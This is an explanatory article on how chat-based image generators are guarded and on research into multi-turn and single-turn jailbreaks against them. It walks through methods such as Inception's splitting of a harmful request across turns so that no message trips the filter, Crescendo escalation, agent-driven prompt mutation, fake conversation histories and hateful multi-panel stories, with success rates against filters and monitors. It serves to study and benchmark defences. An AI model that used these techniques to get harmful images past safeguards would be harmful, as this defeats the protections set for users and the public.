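# Testing the safety guardrails of text-to-image models against multi-turn jailbreaks

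## How a chat-based image generator works and where its guardrails sit

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Many people use these models through a chat service such as ChatGPT or Gemini, where they type a request, look at the picture and ask for changes. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products alone, according to *Introducing Images 2.6*, the company's announcement of its November 2026 release.

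A guardrail is any part of an image service meant to prevent harmful pictures, whether a filter, a refusal by the model, or training that removes an ability. A jailbreak is a request, or a series of requests, worded to obtain what the guardrails are meant to block. A turn is one user message and the system's reply, and in a multi-turn jailbreak the result depends on what the system carries over from earlier turns. Judging a test of such attacks therefore requires knowing which parts an image service has, in what order they act, and which of them take in more than the newest message.

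### From a description to a picture

Most text-to-image models are diffusion models. To train one, developers take captioned pictures, add random noise to them, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that nothing else remains, and train a neural network to predict the noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes some of the noise the network predicts until a picture is left. Modern systems commonly carry out these steps on a compressed numerical form of the picture, called a latent, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability*).

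The prompt steers every step. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, write one step as

ε̂ = F(xₜ, t, C)

where C is the prompt after a text encoder has turned it into numbers, xₜ is the latent at step t, F is the network and ε̂ is the noise it predicts. Because C enters each time, everything in the prompt can leave a mark on the picture. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with text chatbots, where a long preamble may serve as mere background to the final answer. An image model tends to draw the preamble too.

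Changing an existing picture used to mean marking a region and letting the model fill it in. Newer models take a whole picture and an instruction in ordinary language. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho et al., 2026) describes these models as regenerating the entire scene while preserving selected attributes, such as a person's identity, the style or the layout. In the paper's notation, an edit maps an image and a text to a new image (I + T → I), and a session of edits is the chain T₁ → I₁, I₁ + T₂ → I₂, and so on. Each picture in the chain holds the results of all the earlier instructions, so the conversation's content would carry forward in the image even if the service kept none of the text.

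In March 2025 OpenAI replaced the DALL·E diffusion models in ChatGPT with a generator built into the language model GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the generator as autoregressive, meaning that it produces its output as a sequence of small units and predicts each from those before it, much as a language model writes a sentence. Lee and colleagues also list hybrid models, which handle text in sequence and images by diffusion.

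Outsiders often cannot tell which design a service uses. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025), a benchmark of GPT-4o's image generation, offers only speculation about how the final stage turns the model's output into a picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the training data in general terms and leaves out the architecture. Testers of commercial products therefore test the whole service, sending messages and receiving either a picture or a refusal. This matches the position of an ordinary user, but it limits what can be learned from a result. A low rate of harmful pictures may be due to a strict filter around a permissive model, in which case another company that licenses the model without the filter would not get the same protection.

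### One message through the service

Suppose a user has already obtained a picture of a lighthouse at dusk and now asks for a sailing boat in the foreground.

An input filter may check the user's message before an image is made. The crudest filters look for words on a blacklist. Others convert the text to numbers and measure how close it is to known harmful themes, or pass it to a separate model trained for moderation. If the filter flags the message, the process stops.

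The request next reaches the chat model, the language model that holds the conversation. It works out what "in the foreground" refers to, decides whether to call the image generator, and may write the prompt that the generator receives. Because it can also decline, OpenAI's 2025 addendum calls it "a first line of defense", though in the company's own tests its refusals stopped a few more violating pictures while also blocking many more permitted ones. It can also rewrite a request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) explains that the product's "thinking" mode, which reasons before it draws, was trained to turn adversarial requests into safe ones, in which case the user gets a different picture from the one requested.

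Session memory, the information a chat service keeps from earlier turns and uses for the next image, supplies the lighthouse and the dusk. The image model then generates the picture, and an output filter checks it before the user sees it. The filter that ships with Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available diffusion models, compares features of the picture with 17 predefined sensitive concepts. OpenAI uses a model trained to reason about its content policies, together with classifiers for child sexual abuse material.

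Zhao and colleagues, whose paper introduces a multi-turn attack named Inception, compress this route into one line:

I = F_out(M(Mem(F_in(Q))))

The formula reads from the inside outward.

- Q is the sequence of the user's messages so far, {q₁, q₂, …, qᵣ}, where r is the number of the current round.
- F_in is the input filter, which lets a message through or stops it.
- Mem is the memory mechanism, which combines the messages that got through into one input for the image model.
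- M is the image model.
- F_out is the output filter.
- I is the image that the user finally sees, if there is one.

The input filter (F_in) acts before memory (Mem) combines the messages. Although Q stands for the whole sequence, Zhao and colleagues observe that text filters typically inspect only the current turn. They attribute this largely to how some systems combine turns. If a system combines them as numerical representations, there may be no combined sentence for a text filter to read. In the example, the filter would check the request for a boat without taking the lighthouse into account.

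Real products can differ from the formula, which has no symbol for a chat model that refuses or rewrites requests, or for an image the user uploads. OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 describe a first policy check before the request reaches the image generator. A second check, by what OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, covers all text and images passed to the generator, and the same model inspects the result. The card for version 2.5 also describes analyzing input images and prompts together, aimed at edits in which a picture and an instruction are harmful only in combination. A check placed after the chat model can examine a prompt that already draws on the conversation, which a filter placed before the chat model cannot. OpenAI does not state in either card how many earlier turns its checks take into account.

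Some guardrails are built into the image model rather than added as separate steps. Developers can remove harmful pictures from the training data, as OpenAI reports doing. They can alter a trained model so that it no longer draws a given thing, a technique called concept erasure. Or they can steer the model by adjusting its internal signals while it generates an image. Xue and colleagues argue for steering because a prompt filter can catch danger only if it shows in the words, while an output filter acts too late to change how the picture forms.

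Their own results suggest why companies keep the filters anyway. They generated ten pictures for each test prompt with FLUX.1 Dev, an open model, and used two automatic classifiers to count the prompts that yielded at least one unsafe picture. These made up 54% of prompts without protection and 38% with their method. Three of the four older methods they adapted for comparison raised the share above 54%.

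Another guardrail acts on the user's account. For images that could help someone make biological weapons, OpenAI reviews conversations with automated systems and human reviewers, and suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse. If an uploaded picture matches known child sexual abuse material, OpenAI closes the user's account and reports the match to the US clearing house for such cases. These measures may take effect long after an image is generated or blocked, so a test that records only the replies in one session will usually miss them.

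### Three kinds of session memory

Mem can stand for quite different mechanisms. Zhao and colleagues sort those used in industry into three types, which they take from DALL·E 3 and LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models.

The simplest method keeps the full history. The service stores every exchange in a list, labels each entry as user, assistant or system, and joins the list into a single prompt for the image model. If the user's third message changes the season to winter, the model receives that request along with the earlier ones for the lighthouse and the boat, all in the original words. This preserves every detail, but long conversations accumulate redundant text that makes the relevant parts hard to pick out.

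Summary memory replaces the list with a digest. After each exchange a language model writes a new summary from the old one and the latest message, which Zhao and colleagues express as a recursion:

sₙ = Σ(sₙ₋₁, qₙ)

Here sₙ is the summary after n turns, qₙ is the newest message, and Σ stands for summarizing, not a sum. In the example, s₃ might be "a lighthouse at dusk in winter with a sailing boat in the foreground". Summarizing keeps the prompt short but may drop fine detail. According to Zhao and colleagues, DALL·E 3 works this way. The summary is of interest to testers because it combines the user's wishes in a single text, which a filter could check if the company places one there.

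With retrieval memory, the service converts past exchanges into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Exchanges with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. When a new message arrives, the service finds the closest stored entries and passes on only those. A question about the boat's sails would bring back the turn about the boat and perhaps leave out the one about the season. This filters out irrelevant material but makes the outcome harder to predict, because whether an early message influences the tenth picture depends on how similar it is to the tenth request.

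Companies rarely publish these details, so a tester of a commercial service usually does not know which kind of memory it uses. Zhao and colleagues built a simulator, VisionFlow, that can switch between all three kinds.

Developers who build image generation into their own software often use a stateless interface, a programming interface that handles each request without any record of earlier ones. If a developer requests a boat in the foreground, the model draws a boat without the scene from earlier requests. Zhao and colleagues see several reasons why chat windows and programming interfaces differ in this way. Chat subscribers pay partly for coherence over many turns, whereas companies typically charge developers by the amount of text and leave them to manage their own history.

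The researchers go further and write that memory exists only in the online chat services. That is no longer always true. Digital Applied's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a marketing agency's guide to the product, lists an OpenAI API for conversational, multi-step image work. A tester can also imitate an editing session over a stateless API by sending the last picture back with each new instruction. This reproduces the chain of pictures, but it leaves out the earlier messages unless the tester adds them. It also leaves out any guardrail that exists only in the chat window.

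### Blocks and refusals

When a user gets no image, any of several layers may be responsible. Lee and colleagues classify these cases by what the user receives. In a system-level refusal, the service blocks the request and returns an error message or nothing. In a model-level refusal, the model writes a reply declining the request.

Researchers measured model-written and system-level refusals in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. On tasks that called for text, the model wrote most of GPT-5's refusals, while most of Gemini's came from the system. On tasks that called for an image, they found only system-level refusals in both, which they suspect came from additional safety filters around image generation. This is slightly at odds with OpenAI's account, in which the chat model may refuse before any image generation starts. The finding and the account could both be true if the pattern depends on how a tester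 accesses the service, but the experiment did not examine that.

The two kinds of refusal can affect the rest of a conversation differently. In Zhao and colleagues' scheme, a message that the filter stops never enters memory, so the service has no record of the attempt when the next message arrives. A written refusal is part of the dialogue, and a chat model that keeps the full history still has it in context when the user tries again. The user may also learn from a written refusal which part of the request caused it, while an error message reveals little beyond the failure.

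### What the guardrails are meant to stop

Companies decide which images to prohibit, within the law, and their lists overlap but differ. OpenAI's tests for Images 2.5 cover sexual content, hate, violence and gore, extremism, self-harm, political content, abuse, and violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. A catch-all category includes religious figures and fabricated or compromising depictions of real people. Microsoft sets default filters for the image models its customers use. These filters cover categories such as hate and violence and use a severity threshold. For hate, the default threshold is "medium" for both prompts and generated images.

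Few of these rules ban an object in every context. The policy OpenAI published in March 2025 allowed hateful symbols in critical or educational settings and generally allowed violence in art or fiction, though the company tried to prevent photorealistic gore in certain contexts. OpenAI also sets stricter limits for users it believes are under 18, so the same prompt can produce an image in one account and a refusal in another.

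The rules also change. OpenAI had tried to keep its DALL·E models from drawing any public figure. With the GPT-4o generator, it began to allow adult public figures, subject to its other rules, and let those who objected opt out. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, an essay by the company's head of model behavior from the week of that launch, describes a move away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" toward rules aimed at real-world harm. A harmless portrait of a head of state was thus a guardrail failure in DALL·E 3 but was allowed in its successor. A benchmark that applies one fixed list of prohibited images to every product will judge some products by rules their makers never adopted or have since dropped.

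## What a multi-turn jailbreak is, and why checking one message at a time can fail

A jailbreak is multi-turn if it depends on material carried over from earlier turns, whether the user's words, a summary of them, or a picture that the next instruction edits. A tester can check this by sending the final message alone in a new session. If the harmful picture appears just as often, the earlier turns contributed nothing, and the attack was a single-turn jailbreak.

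Suppose a service banned pictures that show a lighthouse and a sailing boat together. A user could break this rule by asking for a lighthouse and then for a boat in the foreground. This relies on session memory, because the second message alone would produce only a boat. The user could also ask for both in one cleverly worded prompt, which doesn't require session memory.

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of multi-turn attacks on text chatbots, write the chatbot's reply at turn t as

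rₜ ∼ V(· | qₜ, Hₜ₋₁)

Here qₜ is the newest message, Hₜ₋₁ is the history of earlier messages and replies, and V is the chatbot, which samples its reply from a distribution that depends on both. By their formal criterion, an attack succeeds if a judge scores any reply within the turn limit at or above a threshold. A user who sent the same request twenty times and succeeded once by chance would meet that criterion, although Li and colleagues say elsewhere that repeating or rephrasing one malicious request is different from a multi-turn jailbreak. The two differ only in the role that the history Hₜ₋₁ plays in the attack.

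### Attacks that are easy to confuse with it

An attacker can send dozens of messages without ever using session memory. In *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models with LLM-Based Agents*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) built a program called Atlas that does this. It has two parts, called agents. The mutation agent uses a model that handles both text and images to inspect the result of each attempt. If the filter blocked the prompt, or the picture strayed from the target, this agent writes several new versions, guided by stored prompts that worked before. The selection agent scores the versions and picks one to send. Against most of the conventional filters in the study, Atlas got a prompt through nearly every time, after 4.6 queries on average. Against the most conservative filter, it succeeded in about 82% of cases and needed 12.6 queries.

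In this setup, only the attacker keeps track of earlier prompts, while the image model receives each prompt through a programming interface without access to the others. Dong and colleagues also consider an attacker who reuses a successful prompt later, which is possible only because that prompt contains everything the attack needs. Atlas is therefore an adaptive attacker, meaning that it chooses each message based on earlier replies, but its attacks are single-turn. Conversely, a scripted conversation can depend heavily on memory without adapting to the replies. In controlled comparisons on text chatbots, Li and colleagues found that success depended more on how an attack organized its intent across turns than on context length or the number of queries.

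A single prompt can also imitate a conversation. In *An indicator for effectiveness of text-to-image guardrails*, Kwartler, Bagan and colleagues (2024) tested DALL·E 3 with prompts that recount three fictional earlier requests and the pictures the model supposedly made in reply. They used a language model with its refusals removed to invent 101 harmful scenarios, plus variations, and rewrite them in this form. They sent both the plain and the rewritten versions to DALL·E 3 and, as a control, to FLUX.1 Schnell, an open model that refused nothing. GPT-4o labeled the resulting pictures safe or unsafe, and people checked those labeled unsafe.

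On DALL·E 3, the share of prompts that led to an unsafe picture rose from 1.3% for the plain prompts to 18.5% for the rewritten ones. The model still refused 58.4% of the rewritten prompts, and the remaining 23% or so produced harmless pictures. Kwartler and colleagues take the rise as evidence that their prompts get past the guardrails, but the share also rose on the control model, FLUX.1 Schnell, from 18.1% to 42.7%, even though it had no refusals to overcome. The rewritten prompts describe the scene in more detail, which probably explains part of the increase on both models.

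DALL·E 3 received the entire invented history in one message, with nothing carried over from an earlier turn, so an input filter could examine all of it. The researchers suggest checking whether the exchanges described in the prompt ever happened. That defense would be useless against a real conversation, because those exchanges did happen.

Another type of prompt lists the parts of a scene. DACA, an older method that Dong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both use as a baseline, has a language model describe the characters, actions, costumes and setting of a forbidden picture separately, then combines the descriptions into one prompt. This divides the harmful meaning much as a multi-turn attack would, but the filter receives all the parts together. If it lets the prompt through, it has failed to detect their combined meaning. In a multi-turn attack, the filter may never receive the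 parts together, in which case a better classifier given the same input would not help.

Crescendo is a multi-turn jailbreak that usually produces text. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, describe a user who begins with a general question related to the real goal, then refers back to the chatbot's answers and asks for slightly more each time. Language models tend to continue patterns and to give weight to recent text, especially text they have generated themselves, so the user can let the model write most of the harmful content. The researchers automated the method by having GPT-4 write the attacker's messages, and made ten attempts at each of 50 tasks. At least one attempt succeeded on 49 tasks against GPT-4 and on all 50 against Gemini Pro. On average, 56.2% of attempts succeeded against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro.

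Russinovich and colleagues also measured how much the result depended on the earlier turns. They took a three-message conversation that led Llama 2 70B, an open chatbot, to write a paragraph containing a swear word, and tested the final message with earlier messages removed. As a sign of compliance, they used the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" rather than with "I", as in "I cannot". This probability was 99.9% with both earlier messages and 17.3% without the first. It fell below 1% when they kept the full history but had the final message refer to the swear word directly instead of pointing back to the chatbot's last answer. Both versions of the final message asked for the same thing, so the higher compliance came from letting the history supply the sensitive part. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), an overview of methods for testing language models, describes models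 that keep no conversation history as inherently more resistant to Crescendo.

The method can also work for images. After ChatGPT or Gemini had produced the forbidden text, Russinovich and colleagues asked for an image to go with it, and got some that the services would have refused to make if asked directly. They show a selection of these images but give no success rate.

### Hard cases

A user whose request fails may open a new chat and try again. If the service keeps nothing between sessions, the new attempt is independent, and a success there is a single-turn jailbreak even if the user learned from the failure. Retries within one chat need more care, because a service may refuse a request once and accept the same words a moment later. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026), which tested conversations that produce picture stories, resent each refused request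 once, unchanged, and counted both tries as one attempt at that picture.

Attacks that split a task across sessions are harder to classify. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe mosaic prompts, in which a user collects permissible pieces from separate contexts and assembles them. Their example is ransomware, a program that locks up a victim's data for money, whose individual functions can be harmless. Because the user combines the pieces, the attack doesn't depend on what the system carries over, so it falls outside the definition. Li and colleagues sort attacks partly by whether a defender must observe one message, one session or several linked sessions to detect them, and they count attacks that split a goal across isolated sessions as multi-turn. Their approach suits a company that reviews whole accounts. The narrower definition works better for testing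 an image service, because a result pieced together from separate sessions doesn't show what session memory contributed.

An attack that turns an uploaded photo into a harmful picture with one instruction is single-turn. The harm may come from the combination of photo and text, but the system received both at once. The attack would become multi-turn if a second instruction built on the edited photo. Uploads also leave a gap in the safeguards because, as Leng and colleagues point out, the starting picture never went through the checks on generated images.

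A stateless interface doesn't keep pictures between turns, so testers save each generated picture and upload it again with the next instruction. But an app that resends the pictures automatically has session memory in practice, even if the image model behind it has none. Whether such a test is multi-turn depends on whether the tester is judging the app or the model.

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) generated harmless pictures with DALL·E 3 and then used a weaker open model to make them explicit. They distinguish this from jailbreaking because the attacker never circumvents DALL·E 3's safeguards.

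The picture stories are a borderline case, because some of them would probably work without session memory. Leng and colleagues give an example from a 1936 Nazi children's book. One illustration shows a prosperous couple consulting a thin Jewish lawyer, and the next shows the couple poor and the lawyer fat and rich. Each picture is fairly ordinary on its own, but together they make an antisemitic accusation. In a chat service, session memory makes such stories easier to produce and more coherent by keeping the characters and setting consistent between panels. A user could still generate the panels in separate sessions, and the accusation might well survive even if the characters looked less alike.

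### How harmless messages could add up

The argument that multi-turn attacks defeat message-by-message filtering has four premises:

1. The input filter examines only the current message.
2. Each message carries part of the harmful meaning, too little for the filter to block.
3. Session memory joins the parts into the input for the image model.
4. The output filter fails to recognize the finished picture as harmful.

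If all four hold, the user receives a picture that the service would have refused to make from a single plain request.

Zhao and colleagues use an inequality to support the second premise. They write MD for the total harm score of the full request, ω for the score above which the filter blocks a message, and N for the number of turns. They assume that the attacker spreads the harm evenly, so each message scores MD/N. Every message then passes as long as

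MD/N < ω, or equivalently N > MD/ω

Suppose a request has a total score of 0.9 and the filter's threshold is 0.3. The number of equal turns, N, must be greater than 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so the attacker needs at least four turns, each scoring 0.225 if there are exactly four. Three turns would score exactly 0.3 each, which is not below the threshold.

An uneven split changes the outcome. Four messages that score 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have the same total, but the filter blocks the first. The outcome depends on the highest-scoring message, so the inequality gives a minimum number of turns but doesn't guarantee that the minimum is enough. Zhao and colleagues concede that no real division is perfectly even, particularly when there are few parts, but argue that an attacker can in principle keep dividing forever.

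### Where the argument can break down

The arithmetic assumes that harm can be split into parts that add up to the original, but filter scores need not add up this way. In the picture stories, two prompts might each score 0.05 and together tell a story that deserves 0.9. The inequality would require four turns for that story, even though two are enough.

The sum can also fail when a message edits the picture. *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) includes edits that remove or replace something already in the picture. Such an edit can reverse the picture's meaning, so all the harm appears at once and none of it was in the earlier message. In these cases, the attacker does better than the formula predicts. Context can also work against the attacker. For example, a battle scene may score as less harmful once the conversation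 has established that it is a painting on a museum wall.

Some ideas are hard to divide. A user can mention a scene's people, actions and setting separately, but a single forbidden object may have no harmless parts that still add up to it. Zhao and colleagues found that filters kept blocking some of their shortest phrases. Their attack, Inception, expands a blocked phrase into a longer description and divides that, repeating the process if necessary. Each round uses more messages. In one failure they describe, the attacker was limited to five queries, and at least one fragment was still recognizably violent when the queries ran out.

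Splitting a request across more messages makes it harder for memory to join the fragments. The original meaning can fade after repeated summarizing, as in another failed attempt, where a request for a beating produced a picture in which one person merely seemed to dominate the other. An attacker therefore needs enough turns that no single message triggers the filter, but few enough that the picture still shows what they wanted.

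How much of the original prompt gets lost depends on the type of memory. With all filters off, Zhao and colleagues scored how closely what the memory passed on matched the original prompt, where 1 means identical and about 0.8 means the same in substance. On one set of prompts, summary memory scored 0.82 and retrieval memory 0.65. On another set, retrieval memory scored slightly higher, at 0.80 compared with 0.76 for summary memory.

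Some companies, such as OpenAI, check the prompt that reaches the generator as well as the user's current message. Even then, a prompt joined from several messages may look harmless. When Zhao and colleagues placed a moderation model between memory and the generator, the success rate of the Inception attack fell only modestly. They suggest that some fragments lead the image model to depict a thing that the joined text never names.

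The result was more encouraging for the picture stories, where a monitor that examined all the prompts so far caught nearly all the hateful ones. The prompts in that study were full descriptions of scenes, and a language model can follow their combined meaning. Leng and colleagues also used a general-purpose model and told it to look for hateful intent in the whole sequence, so the two results come from different detectors as well as different attacks.

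An output filter seems to have an advantage over both kinds of text check because it examines the picture, in which the parts have already been combined. In simulations by Zhao and colleagues, filters on pictures alone stopped more attacks than filters on text alone, though Inception still succeeded about a third of the time.

That advantage disappears when no single picture is harmful. Leng and colleagues adapted 55 hateful stories into sequences of two to five panels, in two languages and three visual styles, and ran each version three times on five Gemini and GPT Image models. Depending on the model, only 2.2% to 6.2% of sessions failed to produce every panel, and some of those failures may have been technical errors. Human annotators judged 80.4% to 99.0% of the completed stories hateful. The two lowest figures reflect weaker drawing rather than better protection, because they came from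 older models that garbled Chinese lettering and so lost the point of some stories. Even when shown all the panels together, the best existing detector in the study recognized only 67.5% of the hateful stories, and one dedicated safety model recognized none.

### Why chatbot attacks may transfer poorly to images

Zhao and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot simply apply Crescendo and similar methods to an image generator. One technical reason is that a text chatbot's history is in the same medium as its answers, so a later answer can draw directly on an earlier one, whereas an image generator needs a separate memory component to combine the turns. Stateless interfaces lack that component, but this is less of an obstacle now. Leng and colleagues ran all 4,950 of their sessions through programming interfaces that retained the earlier instructions and pictures.

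The other reasons concern how the attacks work. Many chatbot attacks give the model a role or set up a scene, such as a history class, in which the forbidden answer seems appropriate. Zhao and colleagues observe that an image model has no persona to adopt. It is also likely to draw the classroom, so each sentence that would help persuade a chatbot moves the image further from what the attacker wants. When they adapted one chatbot method, Chain-of-Attack, to their simulated image service, it succeeded far less often than Inception.

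These points are strongest for an image model on its own. In a product such as ChatGPT, the chat model that writes the image prompt can take on a role and may leave the background out of the prompt. Russinovich and colleagues got their pictures this way, escalating in text and requesting the image only at the end. A simulator that joins fragments and sends them straight to a diffusion model cannot detect the chat model's weakness to gradual persuasion. Even a chat model that resists such persuasion may still pass along a series of fragments that each look harmless.

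## Tests that use a single prompt

The first tests of image generators sent one prompt at a time, and most tests still do. The tester enters a description, receives a picture or a refusal, and starts over with the next prompt. Some testers work through a fixed list, so every model gets the same prompts. Others run a program that searches for prompts that get past a particular model's guardrail. The two approaches can give very different impressions of the same guardrail.

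### Fixed prompt sets

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) published I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), a list of 4,703 prompts taken from real users' requests, along with scores from three automatic detectors. The prompts fall into seven categories: self-harm, hate, illegal activity, shocking content, violence, harassment and sexual content.

In 2022, Schramowski and colleagues wanted to know how often Stable Diffusion, which had learned from billions of pictures scraped from the web, produced harmful images that users had not asked for. Attackers were not the main worry at the time. In one experiment, they generated 100 pictures for each of 50 countries, using a neutral prompt that named the country. A classifier found explicit nudity in 35% of the pictures on average, but in more than 75% of those for Japan. I2P also tests for harmful images that users did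 not request, which is why many of its prompts look innocent.

Later researchers often used I2P as a list of harmful requests, but it is poorly suited to that use. For *JailbreakDiffBench*, Jin, Weng and colleagues had people relabel the whole set. The annotators judged 36.3% of the prompts safe or irrelevant and put another 35.1% under copyright, which is not an I2P category. The share labeled sexual fell from 17.7% to 2.6%. Jin and colleagues treat these differences as faults in the original labels, which is right if I2P is used to test an input filter, because such a filter should let harmless prompts through. The differences matter less for I2P's original purpose, which was to expose cases where a harmless prompt produces a harmful picture.

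Researchers still use the set despite doubts about its labels. In 2026, Xue and colleagues made it the main benchmark for their steering method. Without steering, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large failed on 78% of the prompts, compared with the 54% already mentioned for FLUX.1 Dev. Doubts about the labels matter little in a comparison like this one because both models received the same prompts.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues built *T2I-RiskyPrompt* as a replacement after finding three faults in the older prompt sets. Most sets covered few kinds of harm and left out copyright and politics. Most also relied on automatic text moderation for their labels, with no human check. Finally, many of the prompts didn't produce harmful pictures. By the measure Zhang and colleagues applied to every set, only 32% of the pictures generated from I2P were harmful. Such prompts make guardrails look more effective than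 they are, because a filter is credited with a success even when the picture would have been harmless without it.

Zhang and colleagues' own set has 6,432 prompts in six categories: pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activities, copyright infringement and political sensitivity. These divide into 14 subcategories, based on the published policies of seven companies and image services. The researchers began with 12,251 candidates, some taken from older sets and some written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o polished the wording, and the researchers discarded near-duplicates. GPT-4o then proposed categories, which people checked. The researchers ran the prompts through Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX and removed those whose pictures lacked the intended harm. For each remaining prompt, annotators recorded which visible element made the picture harmful, so that an automatic judge could check for that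 element rather than for harm in general.

With these prompts, 74% of generated pictures were harmful. Some of that improvement comes from selection, since the prompts had to work on two models to stay in the set. Those two models were also among the eight that Zhang and colleagues tested. Stable Diffusion 3 did worst, producing a harmful picture for 92% of prompts, compared with 79% for the much older Stable Diffusion 1.4. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are riskier because they follow instructions better. Selection can't explain the whole gap, because HiDream, a recent model that wasn't used to choose the prompts, reached 90%.

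A fixed set of prompts can also show that a defense works better on some kinds of content than others. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the concept-erasure method TRCE cut the rate for pornography from 98% to 3% but left the rate for illegal activities at 40%. Another method, MACE, left the rate for illegal activities at 15% but did more damage to ordinary pictures.

However, the wording of a prompt set can decide which filter looks best. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Zhang and colleagues found that a keyword filter lowered the overall rate from 79% to 12% and a text classifier lowered it to 17%, while two image filters lowered it only to 51% and 66%. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite order in their multi-turn simulations. The polished prompts state their subject openly, which suits text filters, and Zhang and colleagues had compiled the keyword list themselves to fit their categories. When they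 disguised the prompts with existing jailbreak methods, prompts with invented words got past the keyword filter, and prompts rewritten by a language model got past the classifier.

### Testing filters and attacks separately

JailbreakDiffBench uses three separate protocols. The first measures how well filters distinguish harmful from harmless text, the second does the same for images, and the third runs attacks against a complete pipeline. Testers can then trace a poor overall result to a particular component.

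To test text filters, Jin and colleagues gathered 8,797 supposedly harmful prompts from I2P, 4chan, Reddit, Discord and several other sources. Annotators rejected 36.8% of them as safe or irrelevant, and the researchers kept 3,750 of the rest. They added 2,000 adversarial prompts from MMA-Diffusion, an older attack, half of them with the non-dictionary words removed, and 10,000 harmless prompts from real users. Without the harmless prompts, a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score.

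| Text filter | Harmful or adversarial prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matcher | 15.6% | 1.6% |
| Azure Text Moderation | 32.4% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | 43.8% | 0.1% |
| Google Text Moderation | 75.9% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, shown examples | 76.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 54.8% |

GPT-4o caught the most, but it also rejected more than half of the harmless requests, which is too many for a commercial product. The smaller GPT-4o-mini, with a few examples in its instructions, had the best overall accuracy, at 87%. The keyword matcher did far worse here than the keyword filter did in Zhang and colleagues' test, presumably because it used a ready-made list on prompts from many sources.

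Detection rates differed widely between categories. OpenAI's tool caught 70% of sexual prompts but only 16% of disinformation and 5% of copyright infringement. Whether those last two figures count as failures depends on what the tool is supposed to block. Adversarial prompts were easier to catch than plain harmful ones. OpenAI's tool caught about 70% of the adversarial prompts but roughly 30% of the plain ones, averaging its category scores by the number of prompts in each. Zhang and colleagues suggest an explanation based on their own tests of MMA-Diffusion. The attack replaces the risky words, but a classifier that works on meaning can still recognize the subject. A filter's score on old jailbreak prompts is therefore a poor guide to how it handles ordinary harmful requests, let alone new attacks.

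To test the picture filters, Jin and colleagues generated images with ten models and had people label them, which gave 6,000 harmless and 5,439 harmful pictures. GPT-4o caught 86.4% of the harmful pictures and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the harmless ones. Azure's image tool caught 21.4% of the harmful pictures and OpenAI's caught 4.0%, both with almost no false alarms. Their makers have evidently tuned these two tools to avoid blocking legitimate pictures, or to block a narrower range of content than the benchmark covers.

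The attack protocol starts from 400 seed requests, which are plainly harmful requests that an attack must disguise. They cover eight categories, leaving out copyright because annotators could not reliably check it. In Jin and colleagues' notation, the service returns a picture for a prompt p only if

C_p(p) = 1 and C_i(D(p)) = 1

where C_p is the input filter, D is the image model, C_i is the output filter, and 1 means "let through". Getting a picture is not enough for success. A judge, in this case GPT-4o, must also find the picture harmful, and the picture must match the seed request. Without the matching condition, an attack could score by producing some other harmful picture.

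The researchers ran five attacks on seven open models, with GPT-4o-mini as the input filter and a picture classifier called Multihead Detector as the output filter. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DACA, which describes the parts of a forbidden scene separately, got 57% of its prompts past both filters, but people confirmed a harmful picture for only 8% of the seed requests. For PGJ, which also rewrites prompts with a language model, the figures were 52% and 5.5%. Both attacks get past the filter largely by removing what made the request harmful. SneakyPrompt, which searches for substitute words, got only 7% of its prompts through, but nearly all of those produced the intended picture.

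The human-verified success rate was at most 8.25% in all 35 combinations of attack and model. These figures are for one pair of filters, which was quite strong on the text side. They are still much lower than many published success rates, some of which count every prompt that gets past a filter. Studies differ considerably in what they count towards an attack success rate, the share of attempts that yield a harmful image.

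### Programs that search for prompts

A fixed list of prompts becomes less useful once it is public, because developers can train against it. A good score may then reflect that training rather than general safety. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *DREAM* by fine-tuning copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each to resist the prompts from one testing method, and then testing each copy with the prompts from all the others. Copies tuned on the older methods' prompts tended to remain vulnerable to prompts that were not in their training.

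Automated search avoids this by writing new prompts for each target. Most of the older programs start with a seed request, generate a picture, score it, change the prompt based on the score, and repeat until the picture is harmful enough or the budget runs out. They then move to the next seed, usually without using anything from the previous search. This can be slow. According to Li and colleagues, one such method, P4D, takes about half an hour of computing per prompt.

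DREAM and GenBreak (2025) train a language model to write the prompts instead. The model retains what it learns from each attempt for all later ones, so after training it can produce new prompts in bulk.

The two differ in the feedback they use. *GenBreak* first trains a language model on curated examples with supervised learning, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model sends prompts to a stand-in image model. It is rewarded for evading filters, for producing harmful pictures, and for writing prompts that make sense and differ from one another. Combining these rewards addresses a problem seen in the JailbreakDiffBench results, where attacks that evade filters tend to yield tame pictures and attacks that yield very harmful pictures tend to get blocked. The trained model was highly effective against commercial generators, even though the attacker had no access to their internals.

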